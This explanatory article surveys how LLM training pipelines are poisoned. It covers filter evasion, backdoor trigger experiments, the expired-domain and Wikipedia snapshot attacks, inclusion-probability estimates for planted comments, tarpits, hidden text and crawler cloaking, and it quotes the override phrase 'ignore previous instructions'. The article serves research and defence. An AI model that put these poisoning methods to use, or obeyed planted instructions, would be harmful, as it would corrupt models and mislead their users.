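# Attacks on the preprocessing, deduplication and quality filtering of training data

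## What happens to raw data before training, and where can an attacker interfere?

Most of the text used to train large language models comes from the public web. Developers gather it with crawlers, programs that visit pages and store copies, or take it from Common Crawl, a free archive that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. The raw text is poor training material because it includes menus, cookie notices, spam, lists of keywords, and many copies of the same page. Developers therefore run it through a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that turns raw data into a training corpus. Developers of image models do the same with pictures and their captions.

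The pipeline matters for security because almost anyone can put text on the web, and there is often little else to stop an attacker's text from reaching the model.

Companies tend to keep their data preparation methods as trade secrets, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) complain in *The FineWeb Datasets*, so most public knowledge comes from open projects. Their paper describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads) from the company Hugging Face. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) documents a second corpus, DCLM, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a third, Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models. Nobody outside the big commercial labs knows how closely those labs' pipelines resemble these.

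### One web page

When a crawler fetches a blog post about mending a bicycle wheel, it stores HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, with the post mixed in with navigation links and scripts. The first step is text extraction, which turns that HTML into plain text. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text left in it and ran an extraction tool on the raw HTML instead. Li and colleagues compared two such tools with the ready-made text, and models trained on either tool's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on their main set of benchmarks. Later steps use only the extracted text and the page's address, not the page as a reader would see it.

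The next checks take little compute. FineWeb and Dolma 3 both drop pages whose address is on a blocklist of adult sites. A small classifier then predicts each page's language, and FineWeb keeps a page only if its score for English is at least 0.65.

The bicycle post next goes through heuristic filters, hand-written rules that drop documents based on surface features such as length, symbols or punctuation. FineWeb's filters discard a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in a punctuation mark, if 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. To choose these thresholds, the team computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, set cut-offs where the worse documents clustered, and trained small models to see which filters helped. The rules don't check what a document claims, so a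 post that tells the reader to loosen the wrong spoke passes as easily as a correct one. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say such pipelines rest on the strong assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content.

Deduplication removes copies. Exact deduplication computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that is the same only for identical texts, and keeps one document per hash. FineWeb and Dolma 3 remove near-duplicates using MinHash, which estimates the overlap of two documents from short fingerprints. Dolma 3 then makes a third pass to cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from otherwise different documents.

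More deduplication is not always better. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them hardly improved. In one old snapshot they examined, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they removed, and contained more adverts and keyword lists. They settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter FineWeb many times.

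A quality classifier is a trained model that scores documents so that developers can keep only those above a threshold. It learns what counts as good from a reference corpus. For DCLM, the positive examples were instruction-style questions and answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and the negative examples were random web text. The DCLM team trained a very simple classifier on about 400,000 documents and kept the top 10% of pages by its score. For a stricter subset, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller model to imitate the grades, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. The Allen Institute sorted its pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, dropped the lowest bands, and repeated the best documents up to seven times.

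Some pipelines also use a toxicity filter to remove obscene or hateful text. The filter for C4, an older web corpus, removed every page that contained a word from a "bad words" list. Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, combined rules with trained classifiers.

Papers can differ on the order of these steps, even for the same corpus. *Dolma* (2024) puts deduplication of URLs and whole documents before quality and content filtering, while *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first model trained on the Dolma corpus, lists deduplication after filtering.

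Finally, the tokenizer splits the bicycle post into tokens, the units a language model reads, and represents each one as a number. For Olmo 3, the training software puts these tokens into sequences of up to 8,192 and groups the sequences into batches. The smaller Olmo 3 model updates its weights once for about every 4 million tokens.

Few pages get that far:

| Pipeline | Start | On the way | Final corpus | Source |
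|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | 36T tokens after language and basic filters, 20T after deduplication | 15T tokens (1.3T in FineWeb-Edu) | Penedo and colleagues |
| DCLM | 240T tokens | Heuristic filters and deduplication, then the top 10% by quality score | 3.8T tokens | Li and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 (web part) | 252.6B documents | 38.8B after heuristic and language filters, 9.7B after deduplication | 3.15B documents | *Olmo 3* |

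DCLM keeps 1.6% of its tokens, and about one in eighty of the original documents reaches the final Dolma 3 mix. The Dolma 3 figure makes the pipeline look stricter than it is, because exact deduplication alone removed two thirds of the documents that had passed the earlier filters but kept a copy of each. About 15% of documents passed the heuristic and language filters, and about a third of the deduplicated pool went into the final mix. If a page with no copies fares like the average page at both points, its chance of reaching the final mix is closer to one in twenty.

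### One image and its caption

Image pipelines process pairs, each of which starts as the address of an image and its alt text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of such a pipeline. The team extracted pairs from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and had about 88 billion left after removing repeats. It tried to download 40 billion of the images but got only 16.8 billion, because many links no longer worked.

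A downloaded image is a compressed file. Software decodes it into a grid of pixels and then shrinks the grid, because the model takes a small input of fixed size, often 224 pixels square. A person who opens the original file therefore sees different pixels from the ones the model trains on.

Next, two safety classifiers, one for obscene or threatening captions and one for explicit pictures, removed about 19% of the pairs. Further cuts, including the removal of images too similar to those in the test sets, left a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. The team's best filtering recipe then kept pairs whose picture resembled the categories of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, and whose CLIP score was in the top 30%. The CLIP score is the similarity that an image-text model computes between an image and its caption. A model trained on the remaining 1.4 billion pairs classified 79.2% of ImageNet pictures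 correctly, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the whole pool.

Deduplication by hash also works for images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one byte of the file changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or re-compresses a picture, but a determined attacker can fool it. Gadre and colleagues published a cryptographic hash for every image in their pool for a reason other than deduplication, related to an attack described at the end of this section.

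### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker controls

Poison is data that an attacker plants so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces the field's inconsistent terminology to older work on classifiers, which fits text generators badly.

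Attacks on the pipeline serve four goals:

- **Get data in.** The attacker writes poison that passes the filters. The purpose may be to plant a backdoor, to spread a claim or a product recommendation through the model to its users, or simply to make the model worse.
- **Push other people's data out.** A filter that drops toxic, duplicate or low-quality text will also drop good text if an attacker can make it look toxic, duplicate or low in quality.
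- **Change what the data says after processing.** Extraction and resizing both produce something that no human reader saw, and an attacker can aim for a difference between the two versions.
- **Learn what the data contains.** Here the attacker plants nothing, and tries to infer a secret corpus from things its owner publishes, such as the tokenizer.

The usual attacker controls some public content, such as a website, a batch of comments or a wiki edit, but not the pipeline that processes it. As Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, site owners decide who may post on a page, crawl operators and developers decide what to fetch and extract, and developers alone decide what to filter. The attacker therefore can't guarantee that planted content will be used, so the key measure is the inclusion probability, the chance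 that one planting attempt ends up in the final training corpus.

A white-box attacker, who knows the filters, is more likely to succeed because he can test his data against them before publishing it. The filters for FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 are public, since all three teams released their tools. An attacker on a closed pipeline has to guess the filters, but the open tools are a reasonable starting point.

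Some opponents of generative AI already serve hostile text to crawlers. They run tarpits, which generate an endless maze of pages, and poisoning services, which supply plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page, captured in early 2025, in the released FineWeb corpus. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, and one page in a corpus of that size will not change a model, but this page did get through the whole pipeline.

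### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers don't need to poison a fixed share of the training data. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. This implied that big models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

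The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the most of a given amount of computing, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double the usual amount of clean text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

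The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of a model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

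The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. For that model, the 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

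Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In the first, the researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen, whatever their share. The same held when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers tentatively suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

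If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to succeed, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99 of every 100 planted pages must plant 100 times as many, but a larger corpus doesn't make the attack any harder.

It is less clear how far the result generalizes. Gibberish is easy to teach. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and developers now train for much longer than the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule suggests. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 850 per parameter. More clean training after the poison slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data without running it through a preprocessing pipeline, and a document that ends in hundreds of random tokens is the kind that filters are meant to catch.

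Souly and colleagues also left open whether such a backdoor outlasts post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Two papers from 2026 report different results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It survived three stages of clean post-training and worked in the finished agent, while firing in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. A second way of writing the poison worked much less well. Graf and colleagues planted a preference between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, with no trigger. Instruction training weakened it, more so in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Persistence therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the attacker plants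 and how. The poison for the surviving backdoor also made up 0.1% of the training data, far more than 250 documents.

### The expired-domain attack

A few hundred poisoned documents are a threat only if an attacker can get them into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that getting poisoned data into image datasets had been cheap for years.

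Attackers could exploit the way maintainers shared image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has some 400 million image-caption pairs. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers published only the captions and image addresses, and each user downloaded the images afresh. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve any image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives it. The LAION maintainers had computed their CLIP scores on the original image, so their filter never checked the replacement.

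In 2022, the team checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have taken over at least 0.02% of the images in any one of them. For LAION-400M or COYO-700M, $60 would have been enough to take over 0.01% of the images, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on the day it was released, 30 August 2022. Because collecting its images had taken nearly a year, 0.1% of them were by then on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

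To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each, logged every request and answered it with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

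Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had carried out this attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts. Their paper also describes a related attack on Wikipedia, where editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. Model developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the software reaches it. The snapshot keeps the edit even after an editor reverts it.

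A simple defence against attackers who buy domains is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, so that the download software can reject any file that does not match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers warned their maintainers, and DataComp's published hashes serve the same purpose. However, the check also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized or re-compressed. By April 2022, 175 million of the images in LAION-400M already differed from the originals, and the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand of the affected domains.

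## How often does planted text reach a training corpus?

A poisoned web page can affect a model only if a crawler fetches it and a pipeline keeps it. Poisoning experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, usually skip these steps. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to estimate how much planted text gets through. They studied web page comments because many sites let strangers post them, and spammers have long used software to post them in bulk.

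### The HalfLife estimate

HalfLife splits the inclusion probability into three factors and multiplies them:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text captured | page accepts it) × P(page kept | text captured)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to pages that made it through the step before.

For the first factor, the team searched the HTML of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for traces of comment software. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

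To avoid spamming real websites, the researchers tested the second factor on archived copies. They replaced the comments on these pages with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran Resiliparse, the text extraction tool used for DCLM and Dolma 3. The extracted text included the planted comment in 71.9% of cases. In the rest, the tool discarded it along with the menus and other clutter. Automatically placed adverts are useless to this kind of attacker, because their text never appears in the plain text that crawlers yield. The researchers also installed WordPress, the software used by most of the comment sections they had found, on their own machines with default settings. They were able to post automated comments without an account, and these comments appeared in the extracted text.

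The third factor depends on the filters, and the team used those of Dolma 3. The heuristic filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference, presumably because each comment sits on a page whose other text is unique.

The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. This estimate is rough because, even if the whole sample went through every step, only about 240 pages remained.

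Most of the losses have little to do with the poison, because the filters score whole pages and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. The language filters drop a page in Portuguese whether or not it is poisoned. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned versions. Graf and colleagues don't consider this difference significant. About a quarter fewer pages survive with the poison, but an attacker could make up for that by posting a third more comments. Rewriting the poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not raise survival significantly.

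### The price of 250 documents

To get n documents into the final corpus, an attacker has to plant text on n/p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. At p = 0.0013, getting in the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take about 190,000 pages.

The 190,000 pages are random pages from the crawl, and nearly 97% of them have no comments. An attacker who skips those needs to post only about 6,300 comments, because roughly 4% of posted comments (71.9% × 5.5%) reach the corpus. Choosing pages in English improves the odds further.

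In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, though, only 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) accepted posts without an account. If the same share holds for the 3.4% of pages in the main estimate, an attacker who doesn't want to register anywhere has an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and would have to go through some 820,000 pages. To allow for a lower probability than they measured, Graf and colleagues put the requirement at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

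The number 250 is a weaker part of the calculation, because neither Souly and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues showed that 250 comments of 37 words can plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged about 1,700 tokens for the largest model, while a 37-word comment has about 50. Their documents also ended in gibberish, while Graf and colleagues measured survival for fluent questions and answers.

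Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But 0.13% of Common Crawl is an upper limit on what an attacker could poison through comments. Reaching it would require commenting on every crawled page that has a comment section, and no single attacker is likely to come close.

The estimated inclusion probability may be too high. The team never posted on a live site, and its search for comment software could not detect spam filters or other defences that run on a site's server. It also replaced existing comments, which had already passed any moderation. A real attacker's comments would still have to pass it, and the crawler would have to revisit the page after they were posted.

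It is also unclear how far the estimate applies to other pipelines. Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters, and commercial labs run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages from Common Crawl's. Developers of models for languages with little text online may face a higher risk than the average suggests, because an attacker could more easily supply a large share of that text.

### Do planted comments change a model?

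Graf and colleagues then trained models on this kind of poison. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They chose such claims partly because about two thirds survived rewriting by a language model, while gibberish hardly ever did. Some developers add this rewriting step to their pipelines.

For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 questions, with answers that gave different reasons for the preference, such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned the models on clean conversations.

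Graf and colleagues tested each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer praising the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would favour the attacker's company half the time, and the clean models did so in 51% to 57% of cases. The table shows the change they report in this rate, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size when the poison was written as a chat transcript.

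| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

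Before tuning, the poison worked at every model size. The shift seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data, which fits what Souly and colleagues found. The smallest model at 0.1% was trained on about 2.6 million tokens of poison, and the largest at 0.01% on about 5.2 million. Both shifted by just under 19 points.

For the largest model, the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. If 4% of posted comments survive, the attacker has to post about 260,000 to get a shift of 11 points, most of which disappears in tuning.

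A filter could easily spot chat transcripts, so the team also tried two plainer formats at the 0.1% rate. One marked the question and answer with "Q" and "A", and the other had no labels. Before tuning, both formats shifted the models by 17 to 20 points. In the largest model, tuning left 2.2 points of the shift from the labelled format and none from the unlabelled one, which looks most like an ordinary comment.

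The numbers for the two largest models after tuning are so small that they may be mostly noise. The 709-million-parameter model, for instance, shifted less with 0.1% poison than with 0.01%. The test also compared only prewritten answers, so it is hard to know whether a user would notice a shift of two or three points in conversation.

Instruction tuning does not always remove the effects of poisoning from large models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran a similar test on models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They planted product preferences and false facts, such as that California is larger than Texas, and both persisted through two stages of clean post-training. The amount of poison does not explain the difference. They used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while the largest model in the newer experiment was trained on about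 52 million at the highest poisoning rate. The two teams used different tuning data and different poison, and either could be the reason.

Not every backdoor fades this way. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack's success after clean post-training rose with model size.

### Tools that already feed junk to crawlers

Graf and colleagues simulated their attack, but opponents of AI already run tarpits and poisoning services on real websites.

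A pseudonymous programmer released the tarpit Nepenthes in January 2025. Each page it generates contains dozens of links that lead only to more generated pages. According to the project's description, which OSnews quotes, the pages load slowly on purpose and look like ordinary files that never change. The site owner can also fill the pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a source text. Short phrases look normal, but the sentences make no sense. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, the programmer said crawlers had hit his pages millions of times.

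Site owners put links to Nepenthes on their pages and wait for crawlers to follow them. With iocaine, another tarpit, the owner configures the server in front of the website to send AI crawlers into the maze and other visitors to the real site, according to its documentation. The maze's pages consist of titles, strings of words and links, with no article text.

Poison Fountain is a service meant to damage models. Site owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates new text or code for each one. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species. Futurism covered the launch in January 2026 and reported an insider's claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

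Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Most of the text looked like technical documentation. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 documents and found that 68% contained at least one error, such as a false fact or broken logic. One passage described a baseball game involving a team that does not exist. The service also changes quickly. Its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

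Commercial crawlers fetch generated pages in very large numbers. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) describes a website he built for an invented company, with a practically unlimited supply of generated pages and no limits on bots. The site served a billion requests in five months, of which he attributed 248 million to Alibaba, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. A crawler can get stuck on a site like this because each page can lead to several new ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine, it found more than four new addresses for every page it requested, and still had 5,053 waiting when they stopped it after 1,500 requests. On an ordinary site of similar design, the crawler ran out of pages after 395.

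But a page that a crawler fetches may not end up in the training data. The companies don't publish what their crawlers store or what gets through their filters.

### From the tarpit to FineWeb

Common Crawl does publish what it stores, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the tools' output there. They gathered 173 candidate addresses, mainly from Reddit discussions, and narrowed them down to eight that people had disclosed as serving generated text. They then downloaded every archived page from these addresses and checked its content. The 564 documents they found, all in the six snapshots from January to June 2026, came from three sources:

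| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The home-made tarpit contributed so few distinct documents because it reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses. The other five addresses contributed nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without that text. A third returned only "too many requests" errors, and a fourth served ordinary blog posts. Common Crawl had never recorded the fifth, an independent installation of Poison Fountain.

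All the captured output came from sites run by the tools' developers, so the study provides no evidence that ordinary site owners who install these tools are getting poison into the archive.

The true total is certainly higher than 564. Zhang and colleagues left out another 4,353 distinct documents from two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites. There may be other undisclosed sites, and searching for known poison would not find them, because every error that the annotators had confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared exactly once in the 2,000 responses. The phrases that recurred were genuine text, such as licences, that also appears all over the web.

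The team then searched FineWeb for the tools' output and found the one tarpit page. The released version ends with the crawl of June 2025, so of the three sources only Nepenthes could be in it. Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in four snapshots from 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those snapshots, which held 36 of the 53 pages. The timestamp of the one page in FineWeb matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. FineWeb's language filter had scored the page at 0.985 for English, far above the threshold, although the text was nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas.

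One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that passed the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline. It is about half of HalfLife's 5.5%, but that figure is for real pages with a planted comment, in a different pipeline. At 3%, getting 250 pages into FineWeb would take more than 8,000 captured pages, and Common Crawl captured 511 from Nepenthes in the first half of 2026.

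## Can a web page show readers one text and the training corpus another?

Anyone who visits a page can read planted comments and tarpit text, and a moderator can delete them. An attacker would be safer with text that reaches the corpus without appearing on a visitor's screen. This is possible because browsers and training pipelines process the same page differently.

A browser downloads the HTML, applies style rules that set colours, sizes and positions, and runs scripts, small programs that can add or remove text. Graf and colleagues explain that Common Crawl stores the HTML as the server sent it and runs no scripts. The extractor then selects the text to keep, mostly using the structure of the HTML. It would have to load the style rules, which are often in separate files, and lay out the page as a browser does to determine whether a reader could see a given sentence. Extractors mostly don't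 do this because it is too slow for billions of pages.

### How extractors choose what to keep

Most extractors are sets of hand-written rules. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. The oldest, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and keeps those whose length, share of links and frequency of common words suggest running prose. Trafilatura, which FineWeb uses, is designed to keep more kinds of content, including lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse, which DCLM and Dolma 3 use, applies simpler rules to the tags and runs faster. A cruder method is to turn the whole page into text, including menus, as Zhang and colleagues did when they reconstructed the pipeline behind C4.

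The choice of extractor changes which pages end up in a corpus. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the DCLM pipeline on the same crawl three times, changing only the extractor. Only 39% of the pages that survived the pipeline did so under more than one extractor, although the resulting models scored about the same on standard tests. The researchers suggest keeping every page that survives under any of the three. With slightly looser quality thresholds for two of the extractors, this increased the number of tokens by up to 71%. Keeping all these pages would also give a planted page three chances to get through instead of one.

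MinerU-HTML, which Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *AICC*, replaces the rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. The software cuts a page into blocks, and the model labels each block "main" or "other". The software outputs the original text of the "main" blocks, so the model can't add text of its own. Running the model on every page in Common Crawl would take too much compute, so the software groups pages that share a template, uses the model to label one page per group, and turns the labels into fixed rules for the others. Only 0.4% of pages need the model.

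Ma and colleagues tested three extractors on 7,887 pages on which people had marked the main content, and on 545 pages rich in code, formulas and tables. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the human version.

| Extractor | Main text | Code | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Trafilatura | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

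These scores probably overstate how well MinerU-HTML performs, because the same team built the tool and the test. On a collection of older benchmarks by other researchers, it only narrowly beat Trafilatura, 0.80 to 0.78.

The table scores are also a poor guide to what a model can learn. Resiliparse comes last here, but Li, Gardner and colleagues got their best results on questions about tables from a model trained on its output. That model scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText, which usually deletes tables. Resiliparse only puts spaces between the cells, which seems to be enough for a model to learn from them.

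A page's layout can matter as much to an attacker as its words. Zhang and colleagues ran extractors on 2,000 pages with no article text from the tarpit iocaine. Trafilatura found no main text on 1,999 of them, while Resiliparse returned a median of 1,050 characters and converting the whole page gave 1,277. Pages from Nepenthes, which contain paragraphs, yielded between about 660 and 880 characters with every method.

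### Text that styling hides

A page can contain text that readers don't see because it is the same colour as the background, too small to read, beyond the edge of the screen, or behind a picture. *PhantomLint*, a 2025 paper on detecting hidden prompts, catalogues such methods. Some have legitimate uses, such as hiding an answer until the reader clicks on the question.

The best evidence of hidden text in crawled pages comes from a search for instructions to AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then excluded tutorials and news articles in a partly manual review, which left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two internet-scanning services supplied another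 3,312.

About 70% of the combined total were in places that browsers never display. More than half were in response headers, which a server sends ahead of the page. Headers are not part of the HTML, so they never reach an extractor's output. Extractors also normally drop HTML comments.

The remaining 4,608 instructions were in ordinary page elements, where extractors look for content. When the team opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of the instructions and 236 were visible. Nearly all the others had disappeared. The hidden count may be somewhat high, because the team treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, and many people can read text slightly below that.

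Most of these instructions were commands for a visiting AI system to abandon its task, for example by printing random numbers, and about 4,000 were objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material. None was a poisoning attack on training data. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed a hidden false claim.

Nobody appears to have published a test of what Trafilatura or Resiliparse do with text that styling hides, or a search for such text in a released training corpus. The way extractors work allows some predictions:

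- **Whole-page conversion** would keep most hidden text, since it makes no attempt to select.
- **Trafilatura and Resiliparse** could drop an element whose own tag marks it as invisible, but would probably keep a hidden paragraph in the middle of an article if the instruction to hide it is in a separate style file.
- **jusText** would be likely to keep hidden text if it is long and reads like prose.
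- **MinerU-HTML** deletes style rules before its model labels a page, along with every attribute of a tag except its class and its identifier. Unless one of those two gives the game away, the model has no sign that a block is hidden. The software also shortens long paragraphs, for instance to their first 200 characters, before labelling them, but keeps the full paragraph if the label is "main".

Khodayari and colleagues tested a simple tool that strips out tags. They gave 13 language models pages containing 100 of the instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of cases when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML. The researchers attribute the difference to the HTML, which shows where text is hidden, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. Extracting text for training removes the same information,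 although this experiment tested models reading pages, not training on them.

*ExpShield* (2024) proposes hidden text as a defense. Site owners would add text that readers can't see to protect their writing from use in training. This can only work if the extractor keeps the added text, and an attacker would need the same.

Hidden text mainly suits attackers who control a whole page, whether they own it or have broken into it. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.8%. Anyone who reads the corpus itself can see the hidden text as easily as the rest.

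### Pages made for crawlers

Instead of relying on styling, a site owner can send crawlers a different page from the one human visitors see, a practice known as cloaking. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is easy to recognise because, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it sends its name with each request and uses a published list of network addresses. Every extractor would treat the substituted text like any other, because nothing in the stored HTML shows that human visitors received something else.

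Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites do this. They requested pages from 4,705 of the most popular sites under 15 names, keeping everything else the same. They also fetched each page three times as the Chrome browser, to learn how much it changes by itself.

| Name given | Sites that refused | Sites that sent different content |
|---|---|---|
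| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| An unknown bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Chrome again | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Sites often refuse AI crawlers but seldom send them altered text. Most of the altered pages were shorter or different versions that sites send to any program other than a browser, so the unknown bot received nearly as many. Chen and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Three involved technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent every AI crawler a page with a bank's sponsored text, while browsers and Google's search crawler received the article without it.

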